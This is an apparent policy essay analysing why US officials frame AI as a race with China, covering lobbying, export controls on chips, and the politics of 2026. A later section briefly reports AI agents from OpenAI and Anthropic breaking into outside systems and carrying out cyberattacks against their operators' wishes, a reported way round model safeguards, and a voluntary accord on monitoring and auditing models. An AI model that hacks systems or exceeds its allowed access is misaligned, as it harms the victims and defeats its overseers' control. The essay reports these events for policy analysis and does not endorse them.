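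Company leaders may sincerely believe arguments that also serve their companies' income. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, thinks that investors and companies selling to the military mostly care about profit. But Werner also finds, in the early writings of OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, a deep conviction that the winner in AI takes all and that an adversary must not win. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes that allied countries scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips, and his 2026 essays combine the same worry about adversaries with calls for slower development. Nvidia and its supporters in the White House also make a serious argument that Chinese developers cut off from American chips will build a Chinese industry to replace them. OpenAI's stated reason is that it wants AI shaped by democratic principles,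 including limits on governments that would use it to control citizens or coerce other states.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the survival of the free world depended on beating China to AGI, and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and electric power. Soon afterwards he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. Risking money on his forecast suggests that he believes it, but it also gives him a financial reason to want others to believe it.

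### The people behind the 2022 export controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. This was the most important measure of the race, and profit doesn't explain it well, because American chip companies lost customers. Some of the people who did early work toward the controls were worried about AI catastrophes.

Liu recounts that WIRED traced the key work to several people who had overlapped at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked at Schmidt's commission. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became technology advisers in the White House. Open Philanthropy, which concentrates on global catastrophic risks and gets its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funded both CSET and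 RAND. It also supported the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It had given OpenAI $30 million and had close links to Anthropic.

Three beliefs help explain why people who feared AI helped to organise a race. Washington policymakers increasingly believed, especially after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Anyone who holds all three beliefs has a reason to deny China chips, since doing so might prevent Chinese dominance and also give American laboratories time to be careful. McGuire reasoned similarly in 2026 when he proposed widening the American lead first and regulating afterwards.

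The funders' influence is easy to exaggerate. A grant to a research centre doesn't dictate its conclusions. Washington had also already been restricting sales to the Chinese company Huawei since 2019. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* connects the 2022 chip export controls both to advocates of governing AI through computing power and to a speech that autumn by Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, who wanted the United States to keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. The administration justified the controls by China's military use of chips and its human rights abuses, and didn't mention AGI. The specialists probably made the controls more precise and showed where they would hurt most, but Sullivan's aim already gave the government a reason to want them.

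### Who persuaded whom

Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. They also quote Ó hÉigeartaigh, who judges that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His claim is about superintelligence, and the evidence looks different for the broader idea of an AI contest.

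Officials held that broader idea before companies did, though companies soon promoted it loudly. From 2014 the Pentagon sought a technological edge over China and Russia through its Third Offset strategy, in which AI was prominent. In CSET's count of news articles, the share of AI coverage that used race language peaked in 2015. American alarm grew after China published its AI plan in July 2017, nine months before Zuckerberg's testimony.

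The AGI version of the race framing more plausibly started in industry. In 2017, according to The New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Jacob Helberg, who has advised Palantir's chief executive, was a member of the USCC when it recommended an American AGI Manhattan Project in 2024. But the intelligence agencies left AGI out of their public passages on Chinese AI, and the White House left it out of the Action Plan, so the part of the framing that industry most plausibly supplied spread least in official documents.

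Companies and the White House borrowed each other's language. President Trump signed his order on AI "dominance" on 23 January 2025, two weeks before the White House invited comments, so OpenAI was repeating the president's phrase in its comments. In October 2025, OpenAI argued that America needed more electricity because China had added 429 gigawatts of capacity in a year, compared with 51 in the United States. The White House had already raised the growth of China's grid in the Action Plan.

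The White House probably took some of the practical measures in its Action Plan from companies, since the plan matches their requests so specifically that it is unlikely to be a coincidence. Dinesh found that Meta had asked for a nationwide permit for data centres and quicker permits under a particular section of the Clean Water Act, and the plan included both. It also included exemptions from environmental review, which OpenAI had requested.

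Some of Dinesh's other inferences are weaker. He argues that agencies have a legal duty to consider comments, but that duty applies to regulations, and the Action Plan is a strategy. He also credits Meta with the White House's support for open models because, he says, no other leading AI company discussed them. But OpenAI did, briefly, and Just Security shows that CSET and two other research and advocacy groups also argued for them.

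Industry has lost some important policy arguments despite invoking China. President Biden's 2021 order on competition rejected the claim that America needs its own monopolies to match foreign ones. The Action Plan doesn't mention copyright, an issue on which OpenAI had predicted defeat in the race. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although supporters of the ban had warned about China. Dinesh counts export controls as another loss, because the White House promised stricter enforcement after Google, OpenAI and Meta had asked for looser rules. That example is less clear. Two months before the plan, the administration had announced that it would scrap the rule Google and OpenAI disliked most, and it later allowed some chip sales to China.

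Chip sellers also seem to have followed politicians more than they led them. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that in March 2025 no major technology company was arguing that China should get the leading chips, and that this consensus broke only later. By then, politicians of both parties needed little prompting to compete with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that when Altman testified to the Senate that May, the Republican Ted Cruz wanted to "beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell wanted to "win against China". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu that people in Washington can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. This tactic wouldn't help lobbyists if their listeners didn't already care about China.

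### Two sets of advisers

Hiring may influence policy more than comments or testimony do, because former industry people can shape a policy before anyone outside sees it. President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Sriram Krishnan, another adviser, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI. The people around President Biden had closer ties to CSET, RAND, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic.

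Both administrations presented AI as a race with China, but they differed in how they wanted to win it. Biden's officials tried to keep chips from China, while David Sacks wanted the world to run on American technology and Krishnan dismissed imminent AGI as "a distraction". The advisers' backgrounds therefore explain their policies better than they explain the race framing. They may also help explain why tests for autonomous behaviour appeared in the Biden memorandum of 2024 and disappeared the next year, since more of Biden's advisers came from circles that took loss of control seriously.

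Companies may influence policy most through what they leave out. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In its submission for the Action Plan two years later, Anthropic asked the White House to keep the AI Safety Institute and to test models for national security risks. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #11*, complained that it had "aggressively" sidelined existential risk. Anthropic may have been adapting to the White House's views, since Vance had given his Paris speech only weeks earlier. Officials who read submissions like these learn a lot about Chinese competition but very little about loss of control, which people at these companies are among the best placed to explain.

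## The politics of being tough on China

Lobbyists could get results by mentioning China because policymakers in Washington already saw it as the United States' main rival. That view is fairly recent. For decades, presidents of both parties favoured trade with China and hoped it would make the country freer. George W. Bush said in his 2000 campaign that China was "most free where it is most in contact with the world economy". As late as 2016, Barack Obama was promoting a Pacific trade agreement so that the United States, rather than China, would write the rules of commerce.

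### From trading partner to rival

President Trump abandoned that agreement in January 2017. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) traces the new approach to his National Security Strategy of that year, which treated China's economic rise as a military threat. Kahl, the former Pentagon policy chief, agrees in the podcast *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), saying that the war on terrorism largely defined American strategy from 2001 until the 2017 document and the 2018 National Defense Strategy replaced it with great-power competition. Kahl isn't convinced that Trump believed in the two strategies, but the people around him did.

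President Biden kept the new approach. His officials called China the "pacing challenge", the military rival against which the Pentagon measures its own progress. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), they thought the first Trump administration had sharpened awareness of China but left them an underdeveloped strategy. They aimed to compete while learning to coexist, because they believed neither country could defeat the other without catastrophe.

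AI became important to officials just as they were reorganising their strategy around China. Beijing published its plan to lead the world in AI in July 2017, five months before Trump's national security strategy came out. AI also suits a broad rivalry because it affects missiles, factories, trade and propaganda. If capable language models had arrived in 2005, officials would probably have first asked what terrorists could do with them, a question closer to hazard framing.

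### What a politician gains by warning about China

Kahl describes a bipartisan consensus, "maybe too much of one", that America must compete vigorously with China, but no agreement on what the competition is for. Some hawks want to contain China until Communist rule collapses, as it did in the Soviet Union. Kahl thinks this is infeasible and probably reckless. The word "race" may be popular partly because it lets people with different aims support the same bills.

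In June 2026, members of the administration and Congress described AI in similar terms, as a contest with China. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the "biggest risk" of AI was that China would get ahead. Two days later, Senator Jim Banks called the contest "a moral race for our country". House Foreign Affairs Committee chair Brian Mast cast America as the superhero and China as the supervillain.

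Some members of Congress also have the job of watching China. In January 2023 the House voted 365 to 65 to create a select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which later investigated DeepSeek. Their job gives the committee's members the same reason as the intelligence agencies to concentrate on a foreign rival. They do sometimes hear about other dangers. In June 2025 Beall (2025), a former Pentagon AI official, told them that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that it might require a treaty with Beijing. But he also promised that America would out-compete China commercially and militarily, and a witness may need to say this to get a hearing for a treaty.

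Rivalry with China also helps to pass spending bills. According to Phenomenal World, President Biden used competition with China to justify costly industrial policy after Congress rejected much of his social programme. Both parties supported the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidised American chip factories.

Politicians also have a defensive reason to sound alarmed. If a politician warns of a Chinese attack that never comes, supporters can say that the warning deterred it. If a politician dismisses the danger and an attack follows, opponents have a quotation to use. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that wrongly dismissing a threat costs ten times as much politically as wrongly raising one, and that p is the chance that the threat is real. Warning is then the safer choice whenever

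10 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which holds for any p above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A politician who privately thinks a threat is 90 per cent likely to be false would still do better to warn about it.

The same reasoning should encourage warnings about losing control of AI, because wrongly dismissing that risk would be even worse. It has had less effect there, probably because few politicians have expected an opponent to attack them over the issue at the next election.

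### What Biden's officials said in private

There is some evidence that Biden's senior officials believed in the race and did not talk about it only to impress voters. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that every background conversation with them came back to China. The officials did raise misinformation and lost jobs, but they were "unusually blunt" that every move was meant to keep China from getting ahead. "Nothing else matters, they basically said" is the reporters' paraphrase. If the race were only a message for voters, the officials would presumably have dropped it in private, though a background talk with journalists is still a way of influencing the news.

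In public, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, put more weight on the technology itself. At a briefing on 13 January 2025, a reporter asked him to name the greatest threat to national security. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025), he said that China and Russia would be easy answers, then chose the speed and scale of AI's effects. Days later, he told Axios that he was no "doomer", but he warned about powerful weapons in many hands. Axios added the danger of unleashing capabilities that nobody had prepared for. Sullivan wanted America to stay ahead of China and also to work with Xi Jinping on global rules.

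Within two weeks, a commentary from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, summarized the interview as being about "the catastrophic risk in losing this contest". Sullivan had worried about both losing the contest and what the technology might do, but the summary mentioned only losing and applied the word "catastrophic" to it.

### The hawks' argument

Hawks point first to what China has already done. Kahl calls its nuclear build-up the most breathtaking of the present era, and thinks China is trying to match the United States and Russia. China also claims Taiwan and territory in the South and East China Seas, and these claims could bring it into conflict with American allies. Its hackers have planted malware in American infrastructure, probably so that they could cut off electricity in a war. Its factories installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 35,000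 in the United States.

Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, founded the consultancy American Global Strategies. Its paper *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* makes a similar case. It argues that AI would make China's missiles more accurate and its cheap drones more dangerous, and describes how China already uses AI to follow its citizens' movements and messages. It also warns that poorer countries could build on Chinese chips and models, then become tied to Chinese technical standards and open to pressure from Beijing.

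Kahl shares the last fear and illustrates it with a classroom exercise. His students write memos about a crisis in the South China Sea, then ask an American model and a Chinese one how China would respond to their advice. He reports that the answers are very different. The exercise isn't a study, but anyone can repeat it, and other tests have also found censorship in Chinese models.

Kahl worked for Biden and O'Brien for Trump, so party loyalty alone doesn't explain their agreement. Most of their evidence concerns what China has done or built, which makes it stronger than the evidence that Beijing is racing to AGI. An American official could reasonably see all of it as a reason for better cyber defences, more drones and cheaper AI for poor countries.

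None of this shows that loss of control matters less. Kahl himself worries about catastrophic dangers besides China, including new technologies. But in November 2025 he saw no chance that AI development would slow down under Trump, because competition between states and between companies was so entrenched. That forecast was too confident. In September 2026 OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to slow down and paused training of its most capable models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

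### The critics' argument

Some critics think the race story distorts how Americans see China. In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney (2024) argues that it draws on old racial ideas. It borrows the myth of a "clash of civilizations", in which East and West are separate and opposed cultures, so cooperation seems hopeless. It also revives the "Yellow Peril", an older European and American fear that Asians would overrun or control the West, and techno-Orientalism, which imagines Asia as a place of advanced but menacing technology. McInerney calls the combination "Yellow Techno-Peril" and recommends ways for policymakers and journalists to avoid it.

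Her argument helps explain why some politicians describe a dispute over chips and markets as a struggle between good and evil. It explains the timing less well, because the racial imagery is more than a century old, yet Washington encouraged trade with China for decades before changing course around 2017. Americans also feared losing races to Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Something else must have started the turn against China, though racial imagery may have helped win support for it and may make Chinese offers of cooperation easier to dismiss.

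Other critics doubt that winning would achieve much. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) argues that the nuclear and space races produced new technology, but that the victories didn't last long or mean much. A hawk could answer that keeping up with the Soviet Union mattered, even if building a particular bomb first did not.

### Selling chips to the rival

The United States sells China chips it needs to catch up in AI, which it would be unlikely to do if toughness on China governed its AI policy. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with Biden's export controls. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in 2025, then reversed the decision after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied the president. In the month of the reversal, Trump said that America had started the AI race and was "going to win it".

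Security experts, including officials from Trump's first term, called the H20 decision "a strategic misstep". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended it on television by saying Chinese developers should get "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips and everything that runs on them. Phenomenal World reports that this angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20. In China, hearing foreigners talk of addiction brings to mind the nineteenth century, when British gunships forced the country to accept opium.

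After a summit with Xi in 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy a more powerful chip, Nvidia's H200. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began reviewing applications case by case. Sellers had to show that American customers would not face shortages and that the Chinese buyers screened their own users, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

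In November 2026 Mast published the licensing records, which the government normally keeps confidential. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD to China, and that BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. Some were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

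Far fewer chips arrived. The records mark the sales as "Approved, not shipped", and in July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). This was partly because Beijing wanted Chinese companies to rely less on American technology. It began admitting some H200s in August, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and Nvidia had stopped shipping more without explaining why, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026).

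The politics of being tough on China explains officials' statements much better than their decisions. The race language stayed the same while the policy on chips changed completely. Bessent called a Chinese lead the biggest risk of AI weeks after his own government had approved hundreds of thousands of chips for China.

### Deny or make dependent

People who agree that America must win still disagree about what winning means. One camp, which includes Mast and Banks, wants to deny China chips because America's lead is largest in chips. In late 2025 Kahl estimated that about 75 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing was in the United States or run by American companies, and about 15 per cent was Chinese.

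The other camp wants China to depend on American chips. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, defines the race as getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). By that definition, selling chips to Alibaba helps America win. American Global Strategies is alarmed about China but also opposes most controls on AI chips, because it expects the controls to push Chinese companies towards Chinese suppliers. It dismisses some recent policy as "performative anti-China bluster".

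Beijing is holding back American chips even though its own companies are short of computing power. This weakens the case for selling China chips to make it dependent on them, because Beijing doesn't intend to become dependent. It also suggests that denying China the chips would have a limited effect, since Beijing is already blocking some of them itself. But the size of the applications suggests that Chinese companies want the chips badly, so stopping sales altogether would probably still slow them down.

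The first camp gained influence in November 2026. Huang resigned while facing allegations about his private life, one of which involved an alleged Chinese spy. Days later BIS issued a rule that it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule requires licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences.

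The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), described the rule as a sign of the scandal's influence. It also called the rule "long-awaited", so the scandal probably affected the timing more than the content. Seeming soft on China is therefore politically damaging, but a president who wanted to sell chips was able to put off the damage for over a year.

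### What voters want

Voters do not clearly want a race. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a survey AP-NORC published in October 2026, found that 64 per cent of American adults held that view. A politician who promises faster AI development is therefore going against majority opinion.

Such a politician might still be popular. A voter can want AI to slow down everywhere and also want America to stay ahead if it doesn't slow down. A survey question about speed can't measure how many people think this way, or whether the word "race" changes their minds. Finding out would take an experiment in which some people read about a race with China and others read about the same technology with no rival mentioned.

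Congress has responded to both concerns. In July 2026 members of both parties introduced a House bill to require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). In September President Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax", then signed a voluntary accord with the heads of AI companies on the safety of frontier models. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills. Congress did advance a bill to promote American open-source models and warn the public about the risks of using Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

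## Testing the explanations against each other

In hindsight, nearly every explanation of the race framing can account for President Trump dismissing AI safety warnings and signing a safety accord in the same month. A harder test is to predict from each explanation how official language will differ between agencies, countries and administrations, and what officials will do once a hazard becomes evident.

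| Explanation | Between agencies | Between countries | Between administrations | After a hazard shows itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rivalry is real | Much the same everywhere | Race language strong in the US and China, weak in countries that cannot win | Follows the capability gap, whoever is president | Little change unless it affects the gap |
| Agency missions | Large differences | Similar agencies write alike | Changes when a president reassigns the work | A response only where an agency has the job or the powers |
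| Habits of judging rivals | Much the same everywhere | Each side fears the other | Little difference | Strong response to an enemy, weak response to an accident |
| Hard-to-score risks | Vague on loss of control everywhere | Vague everywhere | Little difference | A clear rise in attention |
| Industry influence | Strongest where industry people advise | Strongest where AI companies are biggest | Follows the advisers and donors | Measures that cost companies little |
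| Politics of China | Strongest among elected politicians | Strongest in the US | Both parties alike since about 2017 | Measures presented as tough on China |

These predictions are rough. Anyone who fills in such a table in December 2026 already knows most of the results, so a correct prediction deserves less credit than usual. Some explanations also predict the same thing, so we can't tell which of them is right even with good evidence.

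The agencies' documents differ a great deal, as the mission explanation predicts. In 2026 the NSA and its foreign partners wrote about malicious hackers in general, the Air Force about adversaries who are catching up, and the intelligence agencies about China by name. They all faced the same rivalry with China, so that rivalry alone would not produce such different documents.

### Presidents and governments compared

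Hine and Floridi (2022), in *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, used language-processing software to compare 16 American policy documents from the Obama, Trump and Biden years with Chinese ones. They identified each document's most characteristic words by comparing how often a word appeared in it with how often the word appeared in a larger collection. They then tested whether the use of certain words changed between administrations by more than chance would explain.

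An Obama administration report on AI and the economy, from December 2016, mentions China three times, or about 1.3 times per 10,000 words, when discussing how well Chinese students do at mathematics. The rate is 8.1 per 10,000 words in the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on AI, and 19 in that report's summary. Part of the difference is that the first report is about jobs and the second is about security. A cleaner comparison is between an Obama-era research plan and two Trump-era documents based on it, which use "American", "leadership" and "partnerships" significantly more often.

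China's progress doesn't fully explain when the United States acted. In May 2018, ten months after Beijing published its AI plan, the Trump administration still saw no need for a large government effort. A few weeks later Jim Mattis, the defence secretary, wrote in a memo to the president that America was not keeping pace with China and other countries. In February 2019 Trump signed an order on maintaining American leadership in AI. Hine and Floridi warn that it is hard to prove the memo caused the order. If it did, concern about rivals reached the White House through an official responsible for assessing foreign threats.

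Hine and Floridi also compared the 2019 order with two congressional documents from the same presidency. The congressional documents had significantly more words about ethics and fewer rhetorical flourishes. Members of Congress need votes too, so wanting to impress voters can't fully explain the president's language.

President Biden's order on AI, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), has a very different title, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". Biden signed it in the same month that his administration tightened its chip controls on China, so he is unlikely to have thought the rivalry had eased. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. His adviser David Sacks then said that R1 showed Trump "was right to rescind" it, according to Transformer. Trump had promised a new direction before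 anyone in Washington could have studied R1, so in this case Sacks used the rivalry to justify a decision Trump had already made.

Chinese texts are a problem for the view that a close rivalry is enough to produce race language. Hine and Floridi found only one national Chinese document that mentioned America, a paper on technical standards that did so eight times, usually alongside the European Union or Japan. In July 2025, days after the Trump White House published its Action Plan, Beijing called for global rules on AI and a role for the United Nations. Davutoğlu, in *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, reads this as an attempt to give China a role in writing the rules, and thinks both governments want control, legitimacy and influence. If she is right, a government can compete hard without describing a race, so something besides rivalry must help explain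 why American officials describe one.

Britain has little prospect of finishing first, and British officials keep loss-of-control scenarios in a government risk register. This supports the rivalry explanation less than it first seems to, because risk registers exist to list hazards. The nearest American equivalent, RAND's assessment of global catastrophes, also treated AI as a hazard. Much of the apparent difference between the two countries comes from comparing a British risk register with American strategies, which again favours the missions explanation.

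### From Mythos to the auditors

The events of 2026 allow a different kind of test, because the same administration faced several hazards within months. In February it still held the position on safety that Vice President Vance had taken in Paris a year earlier. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, said in New Delhi that Vance had sought to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

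Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview in April. Officials responded by drafting an order that would let companies show the government new models before release. On 21 May, Trump postponed the signing hours before the ceremony. According to Fortune (2026), he said that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) gives another account of the delay, citing people who said that several chief executives could not attend. Fortune (2026) reported a day after the postponement that technology billionaires had lobbied the president against the order. The accounts are compatible, since a lobbyist who wanted to stop the order would have had reason to bring up China.

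Trump signed an order 12 days later, on 2 June, without a public ceremony, according to PPC Land. Companies could give the government up to 30 days' access to models with advanced hacking abilities before passing them to other trusted partners. PPC Land compares this review with a compulsory Biden-era requirement that Trump had revoked. Trump ruled out any licensing requirement, and King & Spalding quote a White House statement that overseeing models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The order's firmest instructions were for government agencies, which had 30 days to start strengthening their own networks and to set up a clearing house for software flaws. Nothing in the order dealt with models that act against their operators' wishes.

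Four days later Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. It required rigorous testing of military AI, but also faster adoption by agencies. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees both documents as a turn towards caution and names rogue behaviour by AI models as one cause. The timing fits Mythos better as a cause, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not disclose their models' break-ins until July.

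Klare also points to the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. In February the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared it a "supply chain risk".

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that an American company had reportedly warned officials about a way round the safeguards that would give users the models' full hacking abilities. The requirement applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The Associated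 Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the requirement the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

Lutnick based the letter partly on the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. He allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Users had Fable 5 back by 1 July. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick explained that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He seems to have meant serving the country, which is not how AI researchers use the word.

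In late July OpenAI disclosed its agent's break-in at Hugging Face. A White House official said Trump's technology adviser was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Members of Congress proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt models. On 29 July Trump said "we're looking at controls", but did not want restrictions that meant "all of a sudden we come in second to China". The OpenAI model carried out more than 17,000 cyberattacks, according to Mitchell's *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (2026).

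No controls followed that summer. In early August, Rozen and Alper reported that the Democratic senator Ron Wyden and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon both blamed the administration's ties to the industry. On 9 September, advocacy groups used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the president to publish the testing framework, which was still secret.

When the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development that month, Trump again responded by pointing to China. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) quotes him saying that unnamed "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted guardrails so that AI "doesn't run away", but he also worried about losing America's edge over China.

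Sixteen days later, on 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they stay aligned, during training and after release;
- a team inside the company that checks these controls;
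- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board.

The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That promise would make just as much sense if China had no AI industry. The promise has no legal force, however. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

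On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed that by the end of the month each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. They also agreed that minimum internal standards would be due by 31 January 2027, and that the board committees should have met by then. The White House said the controls should stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the pledges are still voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

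### What the sequence favours

The government took about as long to respond to Mythos as to the rogue agents. The June order came roughly two months after Anthropic's April announcement, and the accord came roughly ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The responses differed much more in force. The June order legally restricted Anthropic's models over a possible misuse, which took them off the market. After actual break-ins by models acting on their own, officials said in July that they were monitoring the situation, and a voluntary accord eventually followed.

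China's role in the argument also changed. Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence as a reason to restrict a model, but in May, July and September Trump cited China as a reason to avoid restrictions. Officials used the rivalry to argue for strong action when the danger was that an adversary might use the technology, and against it when the danger came from the technology itself. The explanation based on habits of judging rivals predicts this pattern, and the one based on the politics of China predicts much the same.

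The comparison has several flaws. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that some people suspected the administration was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. But Mayer Brown describes another developer that limited a release at the government's request in the same month. Anthropic had also disclosed four break-ins by its models by September, yet the administration did not withdraw Anthropic's models again.

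Fear of China was also unusually high in July. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes how Kimi K3, a Chinese model with freely available weights, caused alarm in the same weeks as the rogue agents. Trump might have been more willing to restrict American models if fear of China had been lower.

The law may matter more than either of these. The Commerce Department had often used letters like Lutnick's to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Because its powers concern exports, officials who wanted to restrict an American model had to do so by limiting foreigners' access to it. They may therefore have cited Chinese and Russian spies because they were worried about them, because they needed a legal basis, or both. When an American model attacked an American company, there was no export to control, and the proposal for a kill switch suggests that the government lacked a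 clear power to act. S&P Global (2026) reports that the June letter did not go through interagency review, so bargaining between agencies probably explains little of it. But an agency's powers, like its mission, still affect which dangers it can act on.

The accord gives some support to the view that officials neglected loss of control because nobody could score it. The White House wrote about hacking ability in June. In September, after the disclosures, it asked companies to monitor alignment and prevent unintended intrusions. But Biden's officials had asked for tests of autonomous behaviour in 2024 without a comparable incident to prompt them, so a president who wants attention paid to a hazard can act before there is a precedent.

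Domestic politics may also explain the accord. The capability gap can't have changed much in the 16 days after Trump dismissed the warnings, but the midterm elections were five weeks away. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. Former President Obama had just advised Democrats to campaign on AI safety. Perhaps for the first time, politicians could expect to lose votes at the next election for dismissing the danger.

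The evidence for industry influence is mixed. A voluntary accord suited the companies, and OpenAI's president and his wife had given $25 million to a political fund aligned with Trump. But Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026) quotes an OpenAI executive who said the company had called for mandatory national testing. When leading companies asked for a slower pace in September, Trump held to the race framing more firmly than they did. Other investors and advisers still opposed new rules, so the industry had no single position for Trump to follow.

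### Causes and amplifiers

Two causes were probably necessary for the race framing. One is China's real progress in AI, without which officials would have had no credible competitor to write about. The other is Washington's turn against China around 2017, since a capable competitor that Americans trusted would hardly have prompted talk of victory and adversaries. Companies, funders and habits of judging rivals then made the framing more prominent and harder to question, but it would probably have existed without them.

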